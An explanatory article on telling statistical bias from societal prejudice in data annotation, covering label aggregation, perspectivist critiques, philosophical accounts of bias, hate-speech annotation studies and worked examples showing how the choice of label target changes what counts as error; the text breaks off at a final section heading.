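# Statistical bias and societal bias in data annotation: how to tell whether a disagreeing label is an error, a prejudice or better knowledge

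## The two meanings of "bias" and the argument that separates them

Data annotation means labelling items such as texts, images or recordings so that developers can train or test a machine-learning system on them. An annotator might mark whether a comment is hateful, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers of AI assistants train their models on many such comparisons.

Individual annotators make mistakes, misunderstand instructions and, on paid crowdsourcing platforms, sometimes answer at random, so many projects collect several labels per item. HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts sorted into hateful, offensive and normal, has three annotators per post, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). Projects then combine the labels into one aggregated label, usually by majority vote for categories and by taking the average, or group mean, for ratings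 on a scale. Some instead fit a statistical model that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the labels accordingly. For yes-or-no labels, majority voting is also a form of averaging, because if yes is 1 and no is 0, the majority label is the group mean rounded to the nearest whole number.

People who aggregate labels have usually assumed that each item has one correct label and that disagreement among annotators is random noise that aggregation should remove. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes this assumption as traditional in the field. Under it, an annotator whose labels differ greatly from everyone else's is a problem, and people tend to call that annotator "biased".

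### Statistical bias, variance and societal bias

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for turning observations into a guess at some unknown quantity. Its bias is the average amount by which the guess misses:

statistical bias = E[estimate] − true value

Here E stands for the expected value, the average of all the estimates the rule would give if one could repeat the observations indefinitely. Variance measures how widely those estimates scatter around their own average:

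variance = E[(estimate − E[estimate])²]

The true value does not appear in the second formula. An estimator can be very consistent and still be wrong.

Suppose a microscope image contains 20 cells, and two annotators, Ana and Ben, each count them four times without remembering their earlier counts. Ana gets 17, 18, 17 and 18. Ben gets 14, 26, 18 and 22. Assume these are the only counts each would produce, all equally likely. Ana's expected count is 17.5, so her bias is −2.5, and her variance is 0.25. Ben's expected count is 20, so his bias is zero, but his variance is 20. The average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 6.5 for Ana and 20 for Ben. So although Ana is biased and Ben is not, her counts are closer to the truth on average. Her bias might come from a dim screen, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in her character.

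Societal bias is prejudice or unfair treatment directed at a person or group, so it does reflect on character, or at least on conduct. An annotator shows it by rating the same joke as more offensive when the author's name sounds foreign. The philosopher Louise Antony (2022) contrasts this everyday sense of bias, an unfair prejudging, with an older, neutral sense, a mere "bent or tendency". A coin is biased in the neutral sense if someone has bent it so that it lands more often on one face.

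Writers on annotation also use "bias" more broadly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, uses "biases" for individual annotators' stable tendencies, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the word for shifts in judgement that come from a rater's temporary state while working. Neither use implies prejudice, though a hurried reader could think it does.

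### How disagreement comes to look like prejudice

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that recent work on annotation runs the statistical and societal senses together. Their title refers to perspectivism, the view that variation among annotators' labels carries information and that projects should keep it. The reasoning they object to has four steps:

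1. A project takes the group mean of an item's labels as the true label for that item.
2. An annotator's label lies far from the mean, so the annotator counts as statistically biased.
3. "Biased" also means prejudiced, and people who hear the word in its statistical sense take the societal sense along with it.
4. Every disagreement then looks undesirable, and the project tries to eliminate it.

They reply with the case of an annotator who belongs to the community the item concerns and knows more about its context than the other annotators. The label's distance from the mean doesn't show that this annotator is prejudiced, and the mean itself may reflect prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues also trace the habit of dismissing dissent to another belief, that meaningful differences of opinion come only from technical expertise or the quality of the work. They cite research in which practitioners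 treated diversity among annotators as a bias to correct.

The case is persuasive, but the reasoning it criticizes has other flaws besides the one it targets. For example, if five annotators rate a message's offensiveness from 1 to 5 and give it 1, 1, 2, 1 and 5, the group mean is 2, and the annotator who answered 5 deviates from it by 3.

Statistical bias is an average over many deviations, so this single deviation can't establish it. Ben's count of 14 was off by six cells even though his bias was zero. To learn whether the annotator who answered 5 is statistically biased, a reviewer would need many of that person's labels, a reference value for each (the value the project uses to judge a label right or wrong), and a check on whether the errors lean in one direction. Individual labels are also unreliable evidence. *Beyond Consensus* cites a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent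 responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Fleisig and colleagues use the term loosely when they write that if the mean is the ground truth for an example, an annotator whose label is far from it "is statistically biased". Strictly, one label on one example can have an error but not a statistical bias. This doesn't affect their conclusion, which requires only that distance from the mean doesn't imply prejudice. But a quality check that adopted their wording could flag annotators for a single unusual label.

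The mean is itself an estimate made from the labels, so it has its own error and possibly its own bias. If the message contains an insult that deserves a 5, the group is off by three points and the dissenter is correct, and averaging cannot remove a mistake that most of the group shares. A project that treats the mean as the truth counts every deviation from it as an error, so no dissenter can be right. The appropriate reference value depends on what the project wants the label to measure. Fleisig and colleagues point out that some items may have no single true label, because the task is underspecified or because reasonable people who understand it still disagree. For such an item, the formula for statistical bias has no true value to subtract, so calling an annotator statistically biased has no clear meaning.

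Even if a reviewer has good reference values and finds that a labeller consistently leans one way, that does not amount to prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues mention research on Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" arose because some words, when translated between Spanish and English, refer to slightly different sets of objects. Such a labeller could miss in the same direction every time, and so be statistically biased by the English definition, without ill will towards anybody.

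Prejudice can also make labels lean consistently in one direction. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of contradictions in language data, treats annotation disagreement and societal bias as distinct but interacting. It cites a study in which conservative annotators flagged anti-Black slurs less often than others did and labeled African American English as offensive more often. Such labels could be biased in both senses, which is probably part of why the two are so easy to confuse.

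Distance from the group mean and prejudice can occur in any combination:

| | Prejudice plays no part in the label | Prejudice shapes the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the group mean** | An annotator rates a birthday greeting as harmless, and so does everyone else. | An annotator rates a friendly message in African American English as toxic out of contempt for its speakers, and most of the group does the same. |
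| **Far from the group mean** | An annotator from the group under attack recognises a coded insult that the others read as small talk. | An annotator passes an open racial slur as harmless because he agrees with it, while the others flag it. |

A quality check built on agreement cannot catch a prejudiced label that is close to the mean. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a paper on how to attribute disagreement to groups of annotators, warns that annotators from a majority group may themselves be biased against minorities, citing toxicity models that disproportionately mark African American speech as toxic. Prejudice can also produce correct answers. In *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias*, Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner (2024) used statistical simulations and empirical work to show that bias regularly accompanies even probabilistically accurate responses.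 An annotator could guess labels from the author's apparent group without properly reading the text, match the other annotators most of the time, and never attract a reviewer's attention.

The coded insult also comes from *Are we chasing ghosts?*, which notes that most annotators may miss language that members of the targeted minority recognize. But an unprejudiced dissenter need not have special knowledge. In HateXplain, annotators highlighted the words that justified their choice, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared the highlights on posts that some annotators labeled hateful and others offensive. It measured overlap as the number of words both annotators in a pair had marked, divided by the number that either had marked. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, which is no real difference, and some pairs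 highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Careless misreading is therefore a poor explanation. These annotators seem to have applied different thresholds to the same evidence, although without demographic data the study cannot separate cultural thresholds from personal ones.

A project that drops annotators for their distance from the mean removes both entries in the bottom row of the table and keeps both in the top row. In a particular dataset, dissenters may still be prejudiced more often than other annotators, but anyone who suspects this has to test for prejudice by some method other than measuring distance.

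### Earlier attempts to separate the meanings

Before the argument about annotators, Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, objected that people use "bias" sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation. They proposed a neutral definition, deviation from a standard, with a different kind of bias for each kind of standard, such as statistical, moral or legal. The same thing can then be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US figures they used, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares differ from the share of women in the population, so both professions show a statistical bias. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on a moral standard and on further facts, such as the history of discrimination against women at work.

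Another of Danks and London's examples applies almost unchanged to annotation. If developers train a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh, its training data may have no statistical bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh but a good deal relative to driving across the United States. Likewise, an annotator pool, the people from whom a project draws its annotators, may be unbiased relative to one population and biased relative to another. On Danks and London's view, "This annotator is biased" is incomplete without a standard of comparison. "This annotator's ratings run above the average of our crowdworkers" includes one and is a much less alarming claim.

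They also argue that statistical bias can be the right choice when it keeps a system from being morally biased. For example, developers of a system that allocates healthcare might deliberately train it on data that depart from present facts, so that it does not preserve an unjust state of affairs.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, made a similar distinction for research on automated decisions in lending and criminal justice. They describe statistical bias as the gap between the world according to the data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples and measurement error. Societal bias is the gap between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be. A lender's records of applicants' incomes could be accurate and free of statistical bias but still reflect lower pay for women.

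Their "societal bias" is an injustice in the world that the data faithfully record, not the prejudice of the person recording it. In their scheme, an annotator's prejudice is a possible cause of statistical bias. If most of a pool of annotators rates African American English as more toxic than it is, the labels contain a measurement error that falls harder on one group. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same sequence for arrests, where over-policing of people of colour produces statistical bias in the data when analysts use arrests to measure crime. Statistical bias can also result in morally important bias, as Stinson (2025) explains in *Fuck the Algorithm*. A reviewer who keeps the two senses apart can ask which one caused the other.

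### Kelly's account, and the question of which norm applies

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly tried to say what biased coins, judges and samples have in common. The word comes from lawn bowls, as he recounts in an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly. Makers weighted one side of each ball with lead so that it curved away from the straight path. Kelly likewise describes bias as a "systematic departure from a [genuine] norm or standard of correctness", as quoted in Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024).

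This definition seems at first to unite the two senses. Ana departs systematically from the true count, and the annotator who marks down jokes by people with foreign names departs systematically from the norm of treating people with equal respect. The definition also guards against some bad reasoning about dissenters. A single odd label does not show bias, because it is not systematic. The norm must also be genuine, which, according to Kishore's (2024) review of the book, Kelly takes to mean that it is not merely conventional or statistical. A group mean is a statistic, so before departure from it can count as a fault, somebody has to show that the mean tracks something an annotator's labels ought to match. Kelly does allow a non-pejorative sense, in which a coin is biased by comparison with a fair coin. An annotator could be biased relative to the mean in that sense, but calling them biased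 would then not be a criticism.

Critics have found systematic errors that people would not ordinarily call bias. A review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always confuses two kinds of foul, and does so equally for both teams. The referee's errors are systematic, but they seem to show incompetence rather than bias. The same is true of an annotator who misreads the guidelines and marks every sarcastic post as hateful, whoever wrote it. Kelly accepts that such cases are a difficulty for his account, but answers that he is offering an explication, a more precise version of the concept that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He adds that typical biases violate a symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. The referee and the annotator both at least treat people alike.

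Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, think Danks and London's definition is too broad, because it would make any crime a bias, as a deviation from a standard of legal behaviour. Following Kelly, they define bias as asymmetry instead, and then ask separately whether a given asymmetry is inaccurate, unfair, or contrary to some ideal of how the work should proceed. This helps, but much still depends on the choice of ideal, as their treatment of annotators shows. They call it "label bias" when an annotator's mood or culture influences the labels, and they judge this against an ideal of non-partiality and objectivity. By that ideal, an annotator who recognises a coded insult because of her background is biased, even though she meets the norm of understanding the message correctly and the annotators who missed the insult do not.

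Johnson's own theory is a functional account that defines bias without reference to a norm. A bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open, as when the visual system assumes that light comes from above and so sees a shaded circle as a bump. A short message without context leaves a lot open, so every annotator who reads it relies on biases of this kind, including those whose labels match the mean exactly. Johnson would still need a further theory to say which of these biases are bad. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, by contrast doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. Statisticians will presumably keep using the word their way, but Berker's doubt suggests that other readers may take the phrase "biased annotator" as pejorative.

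Kelly's account gives the two senses a common form and moves the difficulty to the choice of norm. This is some progress, because it shows that a person who alleges bias has to supply a norm. It also explains why the allegation so rarely ends an argument. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly observes that accusations of bias frequently provoke countercharges, and Johnson adds that such disputes often come from different views about which norms are genuine. The four annotators who rated the message 1 or 2 can call the fifth oversensitive, and the fifth can call them insensitive to the insult. Each side judges by its own norm, and a reviewer could not determine which norm to use by collecting more ratings from the same five people.

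## How to recognise the confusion in papers and quality checks

If a claim of bias needs a norm, a reader who meets the phrase "annotator bias" should ask what the annotators are being compared with. Papers usually specify this, but often only in the methods section, through a formula or a choice of comparison group, while the title and abstract just use the word "bias". Some papers compare annotators with the project's written rules, others with other annotators or with the average of a population. Each comparison can support different conclusions.

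### Bias relative to written rules

*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2018), a short paper, describes a test of whether crowdworkers' opinions affect labels that should follow fixed rules. Workers read statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, and label the wording of each as "biased" or "neutral", or answer "I don't know". The guidelines explain both terms and give several examples. There are two statements on each side of each topic. The workers then rate on a five-point scale how far they agree with the topic's main claim, for instance that abortion should be legal. Hube and colleagues expected workers to call a statement neutral more often if they agreed with it, but the paper reports no results.

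Suppose a statement calls abortion murder, and 70% of the workers who oppose legal abortion label it neutral, but only 30% of those who support legal abortion do. Both groups read the same words under the same rules, so something about the workers is affecting the labels, most likely their opinions. This comparison doesn't use the group mean, so a worker who sides with the majority on every statement could still show the pattern.

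The gap alone doesn't show whether the opponents applied the rules too leniently, the supporters too strictly, or both. To find out, the project needs a reference value for each statement, such as a label that trained reviewers have worked out from the guidelines. Hube and colleagues ask whose judgements are more reliable in a similar case, an earlier study in which conservative workers perceived more bias at both ends of the political spectrum than moderates did. The gap doesn't establish prejudice either, since a strong view on capital punishment can influence someone's labels without any ill will.

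### Bias relative to another group of annotators

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used a dataset in which 8,472 annotators had given 135,556 labels to 39,565 social media posts. Each label says that the post contains hate, that it doesn't, or "maybe". The dataset also records the annotators' age, gender, religion and other attributes, and which groups the posts target. Giorgi and colleagues picked one group of annotators at a time and compared its labels with everyone else's labels on the same posts. From the pairs of labels they calculated two numbers:

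intensity = (pairs where the group saw more hate − pairs where it saw less) / (all pairs that differ)

prevalence = (all pairs that differ) / (all pairs)

In an example with 100 pairs, 70 match, the chosen group saw more hate than the others in 24, and it saw less in 6. The prevalence is 30 / 100 = 0.3, and the intensity is (24 − 6) / 30 = 0.6. If we treat everyone else as the chosen group instead, the prevalence stays at 0.3 and the intensity becomes −0.6. "This group overestimates hate" and "everyone else underestimates it" therefore describe the same result, and the data give no reason to prefer either description.

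Giorgi and colleagues say that their measure needs no baseline or ground truth, and that readers should in general take the results as systematic differences between groups. They add that some overestimations by annotators who share the target's identity "might be indicative of genuine insights" that others missed. But they also define annotation bias as a deviation that results in over- or underestimations of hate speech, which only makes sense if there is a correct amount to estimate. Their abstract reports "widespread biases", so a reader who skips the discussion will take away a stronger claim than the one they defend.

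Giorgi and colleagues' treatment of age has the same problem. Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than other annotators, and the researchers suggest that familiarity with toxic language online may have desensitised them. The same familiarity might help young people recognise banter that older annotators mistake for hate, and the measure is equally consistent with both explanations.

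Still, the measure shows the direction of disagreement, which an agreement score can't. Two groups may disagree often but in both directions, so that neither sees more hate overall, or they may disagree rarely but nearly always in the same direction. Giorgi and colleagues found many cases of frequent, balanced disagreement and conclude that low agreement need not mean bias. They also found statistically significant group differences in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group, at a fairly lenient threshold of 0.1 after correction for multiple tests. When they looked only at annotators judging hate against their own group, 16 of 29 comparisons were significant, and in 10 of those the annotators saw more hate than outsiders did. Some of the groups are small, including the 60 Mormon annotators, who showed a considerable difference, so a few people with unusual habits could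 have a large influence on the result.

A low score on this measure is not evidence of good labels either, because annotators who all made the same mistakes would show no measurable bias. Giorgi and colleagues had a small open language model, SOLAR-10.7B, relabel the whole dataset while playing annotators with the same attributes as the real ones. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations then showed a significant difference, and the researchers report that the model had fewer biases "according to our definition". The model's labels hardly changed with the role it played. Without a role, its accuracy against the human labels was 66%.

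### Bias as a shift in the average itself

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) takes the average perception of a whole population as the ground truth for subjective qualities such as toxicity. The paper draws on *Roth v. United States* (1957), in which the US Supreme Court held that obscenity should be judged from the standpoint of a hypothetical average person applying contemporary community standards. On this view, the crowd's average is a reasonable definition of toxicity, and there is no separate fact about toxicity against which that average could be wrong.

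In their model, a rater gives a weight to every observable feature of an item, such as each use of profanity, and adds up the results:

perceived toxicity = sum of (feature × the rater's weight for it)

Raters weight features differently, so their perceptions scatter around the population mean. A project that asks only three people may get an average far from that mean, which Narimanzadeh and colleagues call random error. They reserve "bias" for cases where the population mean itself misses the target. This happens when researchers want raters to ignore a feature, such as the race of the person in the profile picture, but the raters' average weight for that feature isn't zero.

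Under this definition, bias is a property of the mean, so an annotator can deviate from the mean because they don't share the bias. Suppose the wording of a comment contributes 2 points to each of five raters' scores, and four of the raters add another point because of the poster's photograph. The mean is 2.8. The fifth rater's score of 2 is the furthest from the mean, but it is the score the researchers want because it reflects only the wording.

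Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested two ways of collecting labels in a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters. About half the items had an irrelevant feature that lowered the raters' scores on average. In one method, three raters voted on each item and the majority vote became the label. In the other, raters chose which of two items had more of the quality being rated, and the Elo system used in chess converted their choices into scores. The comparisons still reproduced the raters' bias, but generally less than majority voting did.

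They could measure this because they had set the true scores themselves. A project with real data would have to decide which features its annotators should ignore, then find out whether they do. The one experiment with real annotators, on 41 Twitter conversations about climate change, had no independent true scores and served mainly to study how many comparisons a project needs. The title's claim about reducing bias therefore rests on simulated raters. Where researchers haven't excluded a feature, the population mean is correct by definition, so a rater who recognises an insult that most of the population would miss only adds to the variance.

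### What practitioners say about diversity, bias and noise

Everyday quality checks rarely define bias so carefully. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes two assumptions behind many methods for controlling the quality of crowdsourced answers: most workers are reliable, and a worker is more likely to be reliable if she agrees with most of her co-workers on most of the questions they share. Both are sensible when workers are counting cells and a few of them click at random. But a dashboard built on these assumptions measures agreement with the majority, even if it labels the score "reliability". A manager who sees "reliability: 61%" cannot tell whether the annotator is careless or applies a different threshold.

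Kapania, Taylor and Wang, in *A hunt for the Snark* (2023), studied people who commission annotation, through 16 semi-structured interviews and a survey of 44 AI and machine-learning practitioners. The practitioners had nuanced ideas about annotator diversity but rarely designed their datasets to account for it. They cited operational barriers, including a lack of visibility into how annotators are hired. For example, a team that buys labels from a vendor may never learn who produced them.

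Fleisig and colleagues cite this study on practitioners who saw diversity as a bias to correct. Some of them attributed disagreement to poor work or "questionable work ethics". Practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from "noise" that came from ignoring the instructions, and they seldom recruited annotators for their lived experience. The sample is too small to establish how common these habits are across the industry. But it shows that the confusion occurs among people who decide whose labels to keep, which matters more in practice than loose wording in a paper.

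The practitioners' difficulty is partly real. An annotator who skipped the guidelines may submit the same label as one who read them closely and reached an unpopular conclusion. A team that sees only the labels can't tell these two annotators apart, and if it also doesn't know who the annotators are, it has little besides agreement to judge by.

### Annotators who hide their disagreement

Quality checks can also change the labels they measure. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. The team used keywords to narrow 30,897 records to 3,042, read 489 papers in full and kept 346, which three researchers then grouped by theme.

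The review cites earlier studies of crowdwork in which annotators frequently report that requesters frown on subjectivity, because departing from the instructions can lead to rejected work, lost pay and penalties across the platform. Some workers therefore suppress their own judgement and try to guess "what the requester wants". The review calls this "performative alignment" and associates it especially with workers in the Global South.

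If annotators choose labels to avoid having their work rejected, a project's agreement figures partly measure how well they predict one another or the client. Someone who recognises a coded insult but expects the others to miss it has a financial reason to mark the message harmless. The disagreement then never enters the dataset, so no later analysis can recover it. Agreement may even rise after the project starts rejecting outlying work, and its managers may conclude that quality has improved.

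Munir and colleagues mix findings with interpretation. Their counts of papers are findings, as are the results they quote from individual studies, including workers' accounts of being penalised. Their statement that consensus is "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent" is a plausible interpretation. Testing it would require running the same task with and without the threat of rejection, and the review describes no such experiment. It also gives no estimate of how often annotators hide their views.

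A single sentence sometimes contains both kinds of claim. The review says that disagreement about hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, a gap that "only deliberation among local experts can resolve". The percentage comes from a study, but the claim that "only" deliberation can resolve the gap would require evidence that the alternatives fail. The review also criticises a "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which statistical models treat cultural differences as random error. One of its examples is a set of medical images in which hospital logos gave accidental clues to the diagnosis, a serious flaw in the dataset that has nothing to do with suppressing disagreement.

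Because of how its papers were selected, the review is a good guide to what critics of annotation practice have found, but weaker support for general statements about what machine-learning researchers do. Two conferences on human-computer interaction, CHI and CSCW, supplied 187 of the 346 papers, or 54%. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, supplied 18, partly because Munir and colleagues applied a stricter filter to it. A paper could pass the general keyword filter just by containing a term such as "epistemic justice" or "positionality". The review is also not fully independent of the interview study, since Kapania and Wang worked on both.

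### Where the charge of confusion holds

Fleisig and colleagues cite three papers as examples of confusing the statistical and societal senses of bias. One is by Narimanzadeh and colleagues, and another is a 2019 paper by Hube and colleagues on understanding and reducing worker bias.

The charge is mostly unfair to Hube and colleagues' measure. A worker who is asked whether a statement's wording is neutral, but answers according to whether the statement is true or appealing, has done a different task from the one set. That is a quality problem even if nobody is prejudiced and the worker's opinion is correct. Draws, Rieger and colleagues, in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, cite the 2019 study as part of the evidence that crowdsourced annotations can be damaged by biases such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's existing beliefs. Perspectivism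 gives no reason to keep such labels as answers to the original question, though they may reveal the workers' opinions.

The charge is stronger against the language around the measure. The 2018 paper says that the "inherent bias" of crowdworkers affects subjective tasks in general and makes ground-truth data weaker and noisier, but many subjective tasks have no strict rules to depart from. It also says that demographic attributes can become a source of biased judgements, and cites a study in which Indian workers valued the chance to improve themselves and American workers valued emotional benefits. Those are different reasons for liking a job, and neither is a bias in any useful sense. The paper suggests discounting strongly biased workers as one possible remedy. A project that discounted workers because of their opinions alone could lose people who care about a topic because they know it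 well.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues do better on this test than the citation suggests. They distinguish random error from bias and allow that the population mean may itself be unfair, which is close to what Fleisig and colleagues argue. Fleisig and colleagues also rely on the same paper for the point that majority voting discards minority opinions. Narimanzadeh and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent in also calling raters' deep-rooted attitudes "biases", but their conclusions don't depend on it. The stronger objection is that their approach treats the population mean as the truth for everything the researchers didn't think to exclude.

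So the interviews with practitioners best support the charge, because the practitioners appear to have inferred fault from disagreement. In the two research papers, the charge applies mainly to vocabulary.

Keeping the ideas apart can be hard even for writers who set out to do it. *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey that separates disagreement from societal bias, traces disagreement to ambiguous language, annotators' backgrounds and task design, and describes biases as systematic demographic or ideological influences that consistently skew labels. But under societal bias it includes a finding that age, gender, race and education account for substantial variance in labels, which by itself shows only that groups label differently. The remedies it lists for annotated data, such as collecting more labels per item and training models on the full spread of labels, mostly address disagreement and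 would not remove a prejudice that most of the annotators share.

### Warning signs

A reviewer can look for these signs in guidelines, dashboards and papers:

- The guidelines tell annotators to "be objective" or "avoid bias" but don't say which features of an item to ignore.
- The guidelines ask for a personal reaction, and the project then rejects work that differs from other people's reactions.
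- A dashboard has a column called "quality", "reliability" or "bias" that contains only agreement with the majority.
- Agreement goes up after the project begins to penalise outliers, and the team reports this as a gain in accuracy.
- A paper reports a bias score without naming the reference value behind it.
- A paper says that one group "overestimates" or "underestimates" something and also says that it has no ground truth.
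- Someone proposes to remove or down-weight "biased" annotators before anyone has read the items on which they disagree with the rest.

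## Decide what the label is supposed to measure

Most of these signs appear when a project has not chosen a reference value, and nobody can show that any of its labels is biased until it does. This is true even in medicine, where people usually expect labels to record facts. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same annotation decisions twice, once against the labels in a public repository and once against the judgement of an independent panel of radiologists. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as indeterminate. An annotator who disagreed with the repository's label on one of those images made an error by the repository's standard, but not by the panel's, because the panel had given no definite answer.

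*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) borrows a procedure from the social sciences, in which researchers first define the concept they want to measure and later check their measurements for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it is correct. Agreement among annotators is at best evidence of reliability. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television shows by how violent they were and concentrated on getting high agreement. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels may have been right if the researchers wanted to count acts that met their definition of violence, but they were almost certainly wrong as a measure of how violent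 viewers find these shows.

### Four possible targets

The simplest target is a fact about the item, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document. The true value doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and anyone with enough evidence can know it. A labelling procedure is statistically biased if its labels would on average differ from the true value in one direction, as Ana's cell counts did. Experts can still disagree about facts. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement on the grading reached a kappa of only 0.25. Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. The paper adds that for complex items, most raters can be wrong and the real experts can be a minority.

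A project can instead ask whether an item meets a written definition. The true value is then whatever the definition implies for that item, and the people who wrote the definition or trained to apply it are best placed to know it. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), trained native speakers sorted tweets into hate, offensive and neutral under the policy that Twitter had in force when the researchers collected the data. Annotators had to follow the policy even if they found it too lax. Statistical bias here means that labels systematically differ from what the definition requires, for instance because annotators apply a stricter standard of their own. The first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hateful. This review left out hateful tweets that every annotator had missed, so it was better at catching labels that were too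 strict than labels that were too lenient.

The project also has to choose a definition of what it is labelling. Legal, institutional and scholarly definitions of hate speech differ widely in scope and threshold, according to *xList-Hate* (2026). *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) notes that Meta and X have changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, so the correct label for the same post can depend on the company and the date.

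Annotators may answer a question about a rule differently from a question about the facts behind it. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) framed the same task both ways, for example by asking whether an outfit matches a description or whether it breaks a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to report a violation than to report the features that would constitute one. A project that uses factual labels to enforce the rule will therefore probably be harsher than its annotators would have been.

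Other projects measure what a stated population thinks, such as the adult users of a platform. The true value is a statistic of that population's opinions, usually the average or the share of people who would give each answer. Each annotator knows only their own opinion, so the project has to estimate this value from a sample. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) say that capturing a representative spread of beliefs about each item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators. They cite a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. The estimate is statistically biased if the way the project samples or questions people, such as using an unrepresentative pool, tends to push it away from the population's value.

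The last target is the judgement of an affected group, meaning the people an item is about or those affected by a decision based on its label. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that asked women journalists to annotate harassment aimed at them. This is the opinion of a smaller population, so the true value is again a statistic, and members of the group may disagree with one another. The reason for asking them is different, though, and may be their knowledge or their stake in the outcome. Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, where everybody's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, where only some people's views count. They place setting community norms towards the democratic end and medical tasks towards the other, and they treat lived experience as a form of expertise. If the target is an affected group's judgement, a sample that perfectly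 represents the general public can still be statistically biased.

### One message under all four targets

After a concert, a fan writes to the guitarist, "You nasty for that solo." In the fan's dialect, "nasty" is high praise. Five annotators rate the message's offensiveness from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Four read it as an insult and give it 4, 4, 4 and 5. The fifth speaks the dialect and gives it 1. The group mean is 3.6, and her rating is 2.6 points below it.

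Assume the following:

- The fan meant no insult.
- The platform's policy gives a 4 to any message that applies a word from a list of insults to a person, whatever the intent, and "nasty" is on the list.
- Among the platform's users, 20% would rate the message 1, 60% would rate it 4 and 20% would rate it 5.
- Speakers of the dialect would give it 1.2 on average.

| Target | True value | Fifth label (1) minus true value | Group mean (3.6) minus true value |
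|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact:** how insulting the fan meant to be | 1 | 0 | +2.6 |
| **Written definition:** the score the policy requires | 4 | −3 | −0.4 |
| **Population opinion:** the users' average rating | 3.6 | −2.6 | 0 |
| **Affected group:** the dialect speakers' average rating | 1.2 | −0.2 | +2.4 |

The fifth annotator understood the message better than the others. Hers is the only correct label if the project is trying to record what the fan meant, but it has the largest error of the five if the project is enforcing the policy.

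Her label is 2.6 points below the users' average, but the project asked for her own opinion, which she reported accurately and which doesn't have to equal the average. Her label represents the fifth of users who would also answer 1, and without it the mean rises to 4.25, which is 0.65 too high. A project that routinely drops such labels as outliers to remove statistical bias would therefore introduce it.

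If the only instruction is "rate how offensive this is", each annotator has to guess which of the four questions to answer. Some of the disagreement may then come from annotators correctly answering different questions.

### An exact estimate of a prejudiced opinion

Suppose the platform draws its annotators at random from its users and they answer honestly. The expected value of the group mean is then 3.6, the users' average, so its statistical bias is zero.

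Suppose that everyone who would answer 4 or 5 looks down on people who speak the dialect, and would answer two points lower if the fan had written "You're nasty for that solo". For that version, 20% of users would answer 1, 60% would answer 2 and 20% would answer 3, which averages 2.0. Contempt for the speakers therefore accounts for 1.6 of the original 3.6 points. The estimate is still correct, because the users do hold this opinion. Recruiting more annotators would reduce the variance and measure the prejudice more precisely.

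Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. These ratings can be an accurate and useful record of those annotators' opinions, especially for someone who studies prejudice. But a moderation system that used them to decide which messages to delete would treat speakers of African American English unfairly.

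If the project had asked for the rating users would give when ignoring the dialect, the true value would be 2.0, and the same mean of 3.6 would have a statistical bias of +1.6. So the target determines whether the prejudice also counts as statistical bias.

### Enforcing one rule or collecting many views

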